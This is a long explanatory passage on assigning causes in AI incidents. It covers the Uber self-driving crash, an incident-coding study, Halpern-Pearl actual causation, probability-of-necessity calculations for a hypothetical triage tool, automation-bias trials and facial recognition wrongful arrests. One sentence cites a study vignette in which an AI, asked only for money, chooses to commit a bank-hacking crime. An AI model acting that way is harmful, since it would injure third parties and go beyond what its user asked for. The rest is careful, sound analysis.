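About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but managers seldom checked the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed those of this driver. The driver had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had no safety division, and nobody whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

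The NTSB did not include the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian in its statement of probable cause. It discusses the failure at length elsewhere, but as an expected limitation of an experimental system, whose risks Uber should have managed. Someone who read only the probable cause would attribute the death to human error. That would be under-attribution, because the rest of the investigation supports a larger role for the software. When Uber reran the crash in simulation with a later version of the software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

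Volvo, which made the car, also simulated the crash with its own emergency braking system turned on. That system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulated variations and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Both companies were testing their own products, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But an independent British laboratory restaged the crash with a dummy and also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed substantially.

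The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. All six of its recommendations went to organisations: two to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities and one to Uber. In the criminal case, by contrast, a county prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber, and a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

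### Coding the causes of workplace incidents

The NTSB took 20 months to investigate one crash. Researchers who want to compare hundreds of incidents need a faster method, and they usually have only news reports to work from. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort the causes of workplace AI incidents. It started with 1,256 entries in the AI Incident Database and found 286 that had occurred at work. In 214 of those, the AI had performed at least one of the work tasks on the study's list.

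They then looked for mismatches between how the AI had behaved and how workers would want it to behave. They had asked 202 workers to rate how AI should behave in tasks they knew well, using 12 pairs of opposing traits, such as practical or imaginative. For each incident, the model used the news reports to answer whether the AI had shown a trait that workers did not want, such as being too imaginative, and whether the incident would still have occurred if the AI had shown the opposite trait. If the model answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, the researchers counted the mismatch as a cause. They found at least one such mismatch in 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84 per cent.

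Two researchers checked the model's answers for 100 incidents. They measured their agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two coders agree on 95 per cent of cases and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. For the causes, kappa was 0.87 between the two researchers and 0.90 between their agreed judgements and the model's. The paper's limitations section gives 0.89 for judgements about causes, but its methods section gives that figure for agreement on which tasks the AI had performed.

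These high scores show only that the coders were consistent. Both researchers were reviewing answers the model had already given, which makes agreement easier than coding from scratch. If a news story leaves out that a manager had told staff to skip a check, every coder will miss it, and kappa will not fall. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues accept that their second question relies on judgement and cannot establish causation as a controlled experiment could. They also note that the database leans towards newsworthy harms in the United States.

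The questions were also only about the AI. When a lawyer files a brief with cases that an AI invented, the incident would not have happened if the AI had not invented them or if the lawyer had looked them up, but the model only had to consider the first possibility. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues say that their definition does not rule out other contributing factors, so the 84 per cent is best read as the share of incidents that different AI behaviour would apparently have prevented, not the share in which the AI was the main cause.

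They also found, with weaker support, that developers may be responsible for about three-quarters of the mismatched tasks. They inferred this from a survey of 197 American developers, who rated which traits AI should have for the same tasks. If the surveyed developers preferred a trait that workers did not want, and the AI in the incident had shown it, the researchers attributed the mismatch to that AI's developers. But the survey did not record what the teams behind those systems had decided, or why.

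### Where to stop

Even if developers did choose the wrong trait, somebody could ask why. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues point to training, company priorities and economic competition as influences on developers. Critics of the term "root cause" object that this questioning can go on indefinitely. An investigator could trace the nurse's decision to the staffing level, the staffing level to the hospital's budget, and the budget to a government's spending plans. On this view, a root cause is the point at which the investigator stopped. The investigator may have stopped because the records ran out, because the explanation was familiar, or because going further would have embarrassed whoever commissioned the inquiry.

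The objection is right that no feature of the accident marks one cause as the root, but some stopping points are still better than others, because investigators can choose one according to what somebody can fix. Ezell and colleagues take this approach when a factor fits more than one of their categories, and advise using whichever category helps to find the remedy. For example, if developers have rewarded an AI agent for the wrong thing during training, the remedy might be to change the reward or to explain the task better. The NTSB could have followed the Tempe crash back to the commercial race to build self-driving cars, but it stopped at organisations that could act on a recommendation.

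However, what can be fixed depends on who is investigating. Only the hospital can change its staffing, and only the vendor can change the tool's training data, so the two could investigate the same death carefully and name different root causes. Listing both causes with their remedies is more useful than arguing over which is the root.

Investigators looking for what can be fixed may also settle for what is cheap to fix, and go back to recommending that the nurse be retrained. A remedy should have a realistic chance of working. Telling nurses to check more carefully will do little for the 800 wrongly labelled patients who go home if the nurses still have only one minute for each patient.

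Finding a good remedy does not show whether the AI's error caused the harm. Hiring a second triage nurse and testing the tool better could save other patients even if the tool's wrong label made no difference to this one.

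## Testing whether the harm would have happened without the AI error

Investigators usually start with the *but-for test*, under which they can attribute a harm to an AI error if the harm would not have occurred without the error. In this case, they can attribute the patient's death to the wrong label if, without it, the nurse would have kept the patient in and the patient would have survived.

The investigator first has to define the harm precisely. Everybody dies eventually, so the answer to "would the patient have died anyway?" is always yes. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) describes a case where heavy rain in April stops a forest from catching fire during storms in May, and lightning burns it down in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May instead. Halpern and Pearl conclude that the rain caused the forest to burn in June rather than May, but did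 not cause it to burn. In the triage case, the investigator should likewise ask whether the patient would have died within a fixed period, such as 30 days after the visit.

### Two sufficient causes, and a backup

Even with a well-defined harm, the but-for test gives odd results in two situations. In the first, two errors occur together and either would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose the department lets nurses discharge a patient if either the AI tool or a rapid blood test indicates low risk, and both are wrong for this patient. If only one had been wrong, the nurse would still have relied on it to discharge the patient. Under the but-for test, neither error therefore counts as a cause, although the patient went home because of them.

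In the other situation, the nurse acts on the tool's label alone but would have used an old paper checklist as a backup if the tool had given no label. The checklist is also flawed and would have rated this patient as low risk. The patient would have gone home even without the label, so under the but-for test, the label made no difference.

Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of *actual cause*, meaning the cause of a particular event on a particular occasion, that copes with both situations. The investigator lists the relevant facts as variables and writes down how each depends on the others. In the simpler version that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed later, something is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

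1. It occurred, and so did the harm.
2. The harm would not have occurred if it had been different *and* certain other facts had stayed as they actually were. The investigator may choose which facts to hold fixed, or hold none.
3. It includes nothing superfluous. Dropping a cigarette can be the cause of a fire, but dropping a cigarette and sneezing cannot.

If the investigator holds no facts fixed, the second condition is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is an actual cause.

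In the checklist case, we hold fixed that the checklist did not clear the patient, since nobody used it. If we then remove the label, nothing clears the patient for discharge and the patient stays. The label is therefore an actual cause. The flaw in the checklist is not, because correcting it changes nothing while the label is there. In Halpern's own example, two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. By the same reasoning, only Suzy's throw is a cause.

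In the blood test case, holding facts fixed does not show that either error alone caused the harm. The label and the blood result both indicated low risk, so correcting one would still have left the other. The patient would have stayed only if both had been corrected, so the two errors together are the cause, and Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause". Under the 2005 definition, each error would have been a cause by itself, because that definition lets the investigator suppose that the blood test had been right. An incident report would list both errors under either definition, so the choice mostly affects the wording.

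The answer depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the hospital's model of the checklist case has no variable for whether anyone used the checklist, the label and the checklist look interchangeable. Halpern and Pearl compare this to a trial over which of two gunmen killed someone, where the court needs evidence that distinguishes the two possibilities, such as which side the bullet entered from. In the hospital, a record of which screens and forms the nurse opened could provide such evidence. Halpern also accepts that there is no convincing way to prove that a definition of cause is the right one, only that it is useful.

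An actual cause may not have left anyone worse off. In the checklist case, the label led to the discharge, but removing it would not have saved the patient. A good report would include both findings, because a hospital that read only the first might switch off the tool and keep discharging the same kinds of patients using the checklist.

### The probability of necessity

These examples specify what the nurse would have done otherwise. Real investigators rarely know, so they need a probability. The *probability of necessity*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 1999, is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the error, given that the error and the harm both occurred:

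PN = P(no harm without the error | the error and the harm both occurred)

Nobody can observe this directly, because the same patient cannot go through triage both with and without the error. But Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that under two assumptions it can be worked out from two ordinary risks:

PN = (risk with the error − risk without the error) / risk with the error

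If 10 per cent of people die with the error and 4 per cent die without it, 6 of every 10 deaths with the error are extra, and the probability of necessity is 60 per cent.

One assumption is that there is no *confounding*, meaning that the people who experienced the error would otherwise have had the same risk as the people used for comparison. This could easily be false for a triage tool. If the tool mostly mislabels patients with unusual symptoms, those patients may be sicker or less sick than the ones it labels correctly. Comparing the two groups' death rates would then mix the effect of the label with the effect of the disease.

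Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how misleading the formula can be with the wrong comparison group. In a trial that assigned patients to take the drug or not, 16 in 1,000 died with it and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the formula gives a probability of necessity of only 12.5 per cent. But the dead man had chosen to take the drug. Among 2,000 patients who made their own choice, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who did not. The trial's rate of 14 in 1,000 implies that 28 of the 2,000 would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died already account for all of those deaths, so neither of the two users who died would have died without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 100 per cent. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, but the same problem arises whenever the patients in a study differ from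 the patient under investigation.

The formula also assumes that the error never prevents the harm. A wrong "low risk" label could save someone who would have caught a fatal infection on the ward. In the difference between the two risks, any lives saved offset some of the deaths the error causes, so without this assumption the formula gives only a minimum.

Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, illustrate the point with a trial of aspirin for headaches, in which 30 per cent of people recover with aspirin and 12 per cent without it. Ann takes aspirin and recovers. If aspirin never stops anyone from recovering, the probability that it cured her is (30 − 12)/30, or 60 per cent. But the trial would have produced the same figures if aspirin had prevented recovery in everyone who would have recovered without it, and in that case it must have caused every recovery in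 the aspirin group. The probability is therefore between 60 and 100 per cent.

Some courts have used a rule of thumb that asks whether an error more than doubled the risk of harm. If it did, and there is no confounding, the probability of necessity is above 50 per cent. If the error less than doubled the risk, the probability may still be above 50 per cent if such errors sometimes prevent harm. Investigators can often narrow the range of possible probabilities if they know something about how the cause works. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) gives a method for doing this when they know only part of the causal structure.

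### The triage calculation

The fault tree in the hospital example included 1,000 patients with serious heart disease whom the tool wrongly labelled as low risk. Nurses sent 80 per cent of them home. Suppose they would have sent home 30 per cent of the same patients with no label and 10 per cent with the correct label. Whatever the label, 10 per cent of the patients sent home die, and 4 per cent of those admitted die.

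| | Wrong label | No label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients sent home | 800 | 300 | 100 |
| Deaths among them | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Patients admitted | 200 | 700 | 900 |
| Deaths among them | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| All deaths | 88 | 58 | 46 |

The wrong label therefore leads to 30 more deaths than no label and 42 more than a correct one.

The patient in the example went home and died, so this death is one of the 80. The wrong label was necessary for it only if the nurse would otherwise have kept the patient in *and* the patient would have survived in hospital. The formula gives a probability for each:

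- Compared with no label, the probability that the nurse would have kept the patient in is (80 − 30)/80 = 0.625.
- Compared with a correct label, it is (80 − 10)/80 = 0.875.
- The probability that the patient would have survived in hospital is (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6.

Multiplying them gives the probability of necessity:

- Against no label: 0.625 × 0.6 = 37.5 per cent.
- Against a correct label: 0.875 × 0.6 = 52.5 per cent.

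These figures agree with the table, since 37.5 per cent of 80 deaths is 30 and 52.5 per cent is 42. The eight patients who died after admission add nothing, because the wrong label only makes a discharge more likely, so the hospital would have admitted them without it too.

Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky (2024), in *Mediated probabilities of causation*, derive this kind of product for causes that act through an intermediate event, which in the triage case is the discharge. They recommend taking the intermediate event into account when investigators have observed it. Someone who knew only that the patient was wrongly labelled and died would compare all 88 deaths under a wrong label with the 46 under a correct one, and get a probability of causation of 42/88, or about 48 per cent. Knowing that the nurse sent the patient home raises that probability to 52.5 per cent.

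Multiplying the two probabilities also requires that the label affect the patient only through the nurse's decision to discharge or admit. If doctors took longer to see admitted patients labeled "low risk," the label could harm patients inside the hospital, and the calculation would not include that harm.

The nurse's response must also be independent of the patient's prognosis. The patients whom nurses sent home only because of the label must have been just as likely to benefit from a hospital bed as those whom nurses would have sent home anyway. Rubinstein and colleagues call this kind of assumption strong and note that even a randomised experiment cannot guarantee it. It could well be false here, because without a label nurses would presumably keep the patients who looked most ill in hospital, and those may be the patients whom treatment helps most, or the ones who are beyond help.

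The effect could be large. Of the 80 patients who died at home, 48 (60 per cent) would have survived in hospital. Under the independence assumption, the nurse would have kept in 30 of those 48 if there had been no label. If the true number were 40, the probability of necessity against no label would be 40/80, or 50 per cent. It could range from zero, if the nurse would have kept in none of the 48, to 60 per cent, if she would have kept in all of them.

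Evidence about the individual patient can replace some of these averages. If the nurse had typed "calling doctor" and deleted it when the label appeared, the nurse would almost certainly have kept the patient in without the label, and the probability of necessity would rise from 37.5 per cent to nearly 60 per cent. If the timestamps show that the nurse entered the discharge before the label loaded, the probability falls to zero.

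The percentages can add up to more than 100, so they are not shares of blame. By the same method, the nurse's decision to send the patient home has a probability of necessity of 60 per cent compared with admitting the patient. Adding the wrong label's 52.5 per cent gives 112.5 per cent. Dawid and colleagues explain that such a total is valid because one death can have several necessary causes.

### Choosing the comparator

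The choice of *comparator*, the alternative against which the investigator judges the error, can reverse the finding. Given the same patient and the same evidence, an investigator who asks whether the wrong label "more likely than not" made the difference will answer no if the comparator is no label and yes if it is a correct label.

Dawid and colleagues make the same point about Ann, who took two aspirins. Her alternatives included taking no pills, taking a different number of aspirins, switching to paracetamol, or just lying down with her head wrapped in a wet towel. The question of whether the aspirin cured her is too vague until someone specifies which of these alternatives to compare it with.

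Comparing with no label shows whether the patient would have been better off if the nurse had decided alone, while comparing with a correct label shows whether the patient would have been better off if the tool had worked properly. The correct label seems the more natural choice for attributing a death to an *error*, since the complaint is that the tool got this patient wrong. But a hospital deciding whether nurses should see the tool's output needs to know what they would do without it.

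Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, compare humans deciding with AI to humans deciding alone. They call a bad outcome "avoidable" if the humans alone would not have produced it and "inevitable" if they would. "Inevitable" is misleading in the triage case. Of the 80 patients who died at home, 12 would also have died if the nurse had seen no label, so their deaths would count as inevitable, even though they would have survived if the nurse had seen a correct label.

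People with opposing interests will tend to prefer different comparators. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors do, but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that a human would probably have found the tumour, but the hospital argues that because using the system is the best policy, the only fair comparison is with what could have happened under that policy.

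Beckers and colleagues define harm as an outcome worse than some *default*, and treat the dispute as one about what the default should be. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) also measures harm against a default action or policy that the user has to specify. These definitions clarify what the family and the hospital disagree about, but do not settle who is right.

The hospital's argument has some force in the triage case too. Suppose the same percentages apply to the other 9,000 patients with the disease, whom the tool labels correctly. With the correct label, nurses send 10 per cent home and 414 patients die. With no label, they would send 30 per cent home and 522 would die. The tool therefore prevents 108 deaths among these patients and adds 30 among those it mislabels, so there are 78 fewer deaths overall.

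This is a good reason to keep the tool, but it does not show that the wrong label was harmless to the patients who received it. Applying the formula to the whole tool instead of the error would not show that either. The result would be negative, because fewer patients die with the tool than without it. But the tool often prevents deaths, which violates one of the formula's assumptions, so 30 people could have died because of the tool even if the result is negative.

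It is safer for investigators to name the comparator at the start, because if they choose it after seeing the results, they can pick the one that gives the finding they want. If two comparators are reasonable, it is safer to report the results for both.

### Why a 50 per cent cut-off miscounts deaths

Suppose the hospital reviews each of the 80 deaths at home against what would have happened with no label, and has no evidence that distinguishes one patient from another. Each death has a 37.5 per cent probability of necessity, so none passes a "more likely than not" test. The hospital would report that the wrong labels caused no deaths, which is an under-attribution because 30 more patients died than would have without a label. If it used the correct label as the comparator, all 80 deaths would pass the same test, which is an over-attribution because only 42 of them are excess deaths.

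Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, raised this objection to a British government plan to rank English hospitals. Clinicians were to review 2,000 deaths a year, apparently counting a death as avoidable if they thought better care would have had more than a 50 per cent chance of preventing it. If 100 deaths each had a 60 per cent chance of being preventable, the method would count all 100 as avoidable, when the expected number is 60. If each had a 20 per cent chance, it would count none, when the expected number is 20.

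Abel and Lyratzopoulos recommend keeping the probabilities and multiplying their average by the number of deaths. For the 80 triage deaths, the average probability is 0.375, which gives the 30 excess deaths. The hospital can therefore estimate well how many people died because of the wrong labels without being able to tell any family that their relative was one of them. Trials and gradual rollouts can provide estimates of such totals without anyone judging individual deaths.

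### Asking reviewers who do not know the outcome

The calculation is only as accurate as its inputs. If the hospital logs both labels and decisions, it can find out how often nurses discharge wrongly labelled patients. But once every nurse sees the tool's output, the hospital has no current record of what they would do without it.

An investigator can estimate this by reconstructing the case and giving it to triage nurses from other hospitals who do not know how it ended. The investigator randomly assigns each nurse to see the case with the wrong label, no label or the correct label, and asks whether they would send the patient home. The share who say yes in each group estimates the corresponding percentage. Each nurse should see only one version, because someone who has read "low risk" cannot reliably judge the case as if they had not. The nurses should also have one minute to decide, as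 the original nurse did, and see the case among ordinary ones so that it doesn't stand out.

If the true discharge rate with a correct label is 10 per cent, the investigator needs about 140 nurses in that group alone to estimate it to within 5 percentage points. An error of that size matters because, if the rate were 15 per cent, the probability of necessity against a correct label would be 0.8125 × 0.6, or about 49 per cent instead of 52.5, and the death would no longer pass a "more likely than not" test. The method also shows only how nurses in general respond to the label, but the nurse on duty that night may have been unusually trusting or careful.

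Reviewers should not know the outcome, because knowing it changes how they judge the earlier decisions. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) sent four case descriptions to 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians. Each description randomly included a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome. In a case of abdominal pain, where the care was identical in all versions, 84 per cent of the doctors who did not know the outcome rated the care as adequate, compared with 88 per cent of those who read that the patient recovered and 44 per cent of those who read that the patient fared badly.

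Knowing the outcome also made it seem more predictable. Doctors who did not know how the abdominal case ended put the chance of a bad outcome at about 15 per cent on average, while those who knew it had ended badly put it at 32 per cent. Ratings shifted in the same way in two of the other cases, but did not differ significantly in the fourth, a headache for which the patient had received excellent care. More experienced doctors were no less prone to the bias.

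In the triage case, this bias could produce a false finding against the AI. Reviewers who know that the patient died will tend to think that the danger was obvious and that they would have called a doctor. If the hospital takes the 80 per cent from its logs, but hindsight leads reviewers to estimate the discharge rate with no label at 10 per cent instead of 30, the probability of necessity against no label rises from 37.5 to 52.5 per cent.

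Many studies of hospital deaths ask experts how likely it is that the patient would have survived with better care. This saves effort, but the answers depend heavily on which experts are asked. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) analysed reviews of 191 deaths in Britain and 111 in the United States. In most cases, several doctors had read the file and rated how preventable the death was. Only 27 per cent of the variation in the British ratings and 23 per cent in the American ones reflected differences between the deaths. The rest came from some reviewers being harsher than others, and from inconsistency.

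Averaging several reviews helps. If a single review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.25, 12 reviews are needed to reach a reliability of 0.8, which is Manaseki-Holland and colleagues' target for judging a single death. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* assigned four randomly chosen physicians to each death, which would give a reliability of about 0.57 if *r* were also 0.25 for those physicians.

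Even perfectly consistent reviewers could all be wrong. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found no good evidence that deaths reviewers rate as 40 per cent preventable are preventable 40 per cent of the time. They argue that the ratings at best rank deaths correctly by how preventable they were. They suggest that reviewers judge the quality of care instead of estimating whether a death was preventable.

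People can disagree about what would have happened even when they agree on the facts. Carro and Lagnado also gave 50 volunteers a version of the bank-hacking story in which the user asks only for money and the AI chooses the crime. The volunteers estimated how likely the losses would have been without the user. Their answers averaged 38 out of 100 and varied widely (standard deviation 38).

Giving nurses different versions of the case avoids part of this problem, because they make the kind of decision they make every day and the investigator works out the probability from their choices. But their choices cannot show whether the patient would have survived in hospital. To estimate that, the investigator has to use the records of similar patients, who may have been more or less ill, or go back to asking doctors for estimates.

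## Judging whether the human check could have worked

In the triage calculation, nurses send home 80 per cent of the patients the tool wrongly labels low risk. The hospital could still truthfully tell the dead patient's family that a trained nurse had reviewed the label. A brief from AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that plans for human review are based on the assumption that reviewers are effective and consistent, which is not always true. Investigators therefore have to examine the human check as closely as the AI.

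### What a reviewer needs

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite recent work on medical oversight which argues that a clinician's presence is not enough without the knowledge to judge the output, the attention to do so, the authority to overrule it, and a chance to step in while that can still change the result. An investigator can ask whether the reviewer had enough information, time, skill and authority.

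The triage nurse had much of the information needed for the check, because the symptoms and vital signs were on the screen and the patient was in the room. Many reviewers have less. Someone who sees only an AI's two-page summary of a long medical file can tell whether the summary is coherent, but not whether it leaves out a heart attack.

To judge whether there was enough time, the investigator can ask several nurses to check a label properly and time them. If each check takes four minutes, checking 60 patients would take four hours, but a nurse with one minute per patient has only one hour. Skill includes knowing medicine and knowing where the tool tends to fail. The vendor in the example never mentioned unusual heart symptoms, so even an excellent nurse had no particular reason to distrust the label.

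People who check an AI tool's output may have the authority to overrule it on paper but not in practice. For example, a hospital's policy may let nurses overrule the tool while managers question every nurse who does. The investigator should find out how often nurses overruled the tool in the past year, and what happened to those who did.

The investigator also needs to know whether a competent colleague would have done the same thing in the same conditions. Safety specialists call this the *substitution test*. The investigator can apply it using the experiment in which nurses from other hospitals judge the reconstructed case. If about 80 per cent of them also send the patient home after reading "low risk", replacing or retraining the original nurse is unlikely to protect the next patient.

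However, the substitution test compares the reviewer with normal practice, which may itself be poor. In 2023 police in Reno, Nevada, wrongly arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's facial recognition system matched him to someone else. According to Biometric Update, the arresting officer testified that the department's custom was to accept such matches from reputable businesses as identification. He has since attended a training session on the technology and admitted he would not make the same decision again. His colleagues would apparently have made the same arrest, so he passes the test, but the department's practice looks poor. A judge has allowed Killinger to add the city to his lawsuit over its training.

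### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence should lead them to reject it. Researchers measure it by giving people advice that the researchers know to be wrong.

In a 2023 randomised study, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases, some of which came with advice from a deliberately biased AI model. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that the biased advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the advice, which could have helped them notice that the model was relying on the wrong things, but the explanations did not significantly protect them from the biased advice.

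Experienced reviewers are better at catching AI errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

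Those studies used AI that suggested a diagnosis or a category. Language models also write fluent arguments for their suggestions, and doctors can choose when to consult them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians averaged 73.3 per cent, and the others averaged 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

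About 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Only three of the six cases contained planted errors, so if the sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the gap on those three cases was about 28 points. The Pakistani trial shows that a 20-hour course and the freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to protect these physicians from the errors. It doesn't show that doctors trust language models more than they trusted the older systems, because it compared wrong advice with correct advice, which would normally produce a larger gap than the 2023 study's comparison of biased advice with no advice.

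*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a remedy. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a score for each recommendation, both based on ratings by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). We can't tell from the trial whether the accuracy figure or the traffic light made the difference. Because both groups received the planted errors, we also can't tell how much the errors still lowered the scores of physicians who saw the warnings.

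Citations are a more common safeguard, and they can mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer with sources from an AI system, CORA, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The researchers did not plant CORA's errors. The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent alone to 82.6 per cent with CORA.

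In 48 cases, a physician had been right and CORA was wrong. When physicians thought that none of the sources supported CORA, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These groups are small. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign the citations at random, so the more persuasive errors may have come on harder questions. Still, a citation that seems to support a wrong answer probably gives a reviewer a reason to stop checking.

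Some recent trials report more reassuring results, but a low rate of harm across all observations can still mean that a large share of the AI's errors did harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in only 0.6 per cent of observations, and 0.2 per cent met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Both figures are shares of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right. The 0.2 per cent would amount to a fifth of the AI's errors if it had been wrong in 1 per cent of observations, but only one in fifty if it had been wrong in 10 per cent.

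*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* studied doctors in ordinary practice and found that a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The doctors were apparently not copying its assessments wholesale, but the comparison does not show what they did when an assessment was wrong.

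An investigator can't assume that a doctor and an AI together will catch more errors than the AI alone. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 clinicians who received the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises the trial, both arrangements produced better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone. A trial this small could have missed a modest benefit.

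### Why a second check may add little

A hospital that learns how many errors get past one reviewer may decide to add another. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 per cent of the errors. If they miss them independently, the share that gets past both is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 per cent.

But the second 10 per cent has to apply to the errors that the first reviewer missed, and those may be much harder to catch. If the second reviewer sees the first one's conclusion and misses 70 per cent of what the first missed, the share is

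0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07, or 7 per cent.

In that case, the first check misses ten of every hundred errors, and the second catches only three of those ten instead of nine. The hospital pays for the second reviewer's time either way, and both signatures appear in the file.

Hiding the first conclusion from the second reviewer does not make the two reviewers fully independent, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose each reviewer misses 2 per cent of the easier half of the errors and 18 per cent of the harder half. Each still misses 10 per cent on average, but the share that both miss is (0.02² + 0.18²)/2, or about 1.6 per cent. The share would be 1 per cent if the reviewers were fully independent and 7 per cent if the second saw the first conclusion, so most of the increase over 1 per cent in this example comes from showing that conclusion.

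In the triage case, suppose a senior nurse reviews all 800 wrongly labelled patients marked for discharge before any of them leave. If the senior nurse sees neither the label nor the first nurse's decision, and sends home 30 per cent, the same share as nurses working without a label, 240 patients leave. The true number would probably be higher, because patients whom one nurse sends home tend to look well to the next nurse too. If the senior nurse sees both the label and the decision and approves 90 per cent of the discharges, 720 patients leave.

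Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. A hospital could ask the nurse to enter a rating before the label appears. This takes time and does not remove the bias, since the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study still showed it after answering first. But it records what the nurse thought without the AI, which is the information investigators most often lack.

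### Facial recognition and the photo line-up

Police investigations have several human checks between an AI output and an arrest. A facial recognition program compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of photos and returns the most similar faces. A detective looks at the match, a witness may look at a photo line-up, and a judge decides whether to issue a warrant. In some American cases, all of them accepted a false match.

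Line-ups work best when police suspect someone for reasons unrelated to appearance. If a fingerprint leads them to an innocent man and a witness guesses among six photos, he has a one in six chance of being picked. A facial recognition search selects people because they look like the culprit. Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explain that a false match will often be a lookalike, and that police then place that person's photo among fillers who look less like the culprit. The witness picks the closest face, and the police treat the choice as confirmation. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed line-ups of this kind.

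The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit was the first wrongful arrest based on a face recognition match to become public. In 2018 someone stole several watches from a Shinola store. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, police sent a blurry still from the surveillance video to the Michigan State Police. Their search returned a possible match to an expired driver's licence photo of Williams. The ACLU represented him, so most of the details come from his side of the case.

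ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) states that a detective then prepared a line-up of Williams's current licence photo and five others, and arranged for a security contractor working for Shinola to view it. The detectives did not take statements from people who had been in the store, or collect fingerprints or DNA. The contractor had not been in the store on the day of the theft, so had no memory of the thief for the line-up to test. At best, the contractor could repeat the computer's comparison of one face with another. Police arrested Williams at his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two children. The complaint states that he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft.

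The detectives do badly on the tests for a reviewer. They had more than a year, they were free to drop the lead, and they could have asked Williams where he had been. They may not have known how often such searches produce lookalikes. If so, their department should have filled that gap in their skills. The contractor had too little information to be a useful check.

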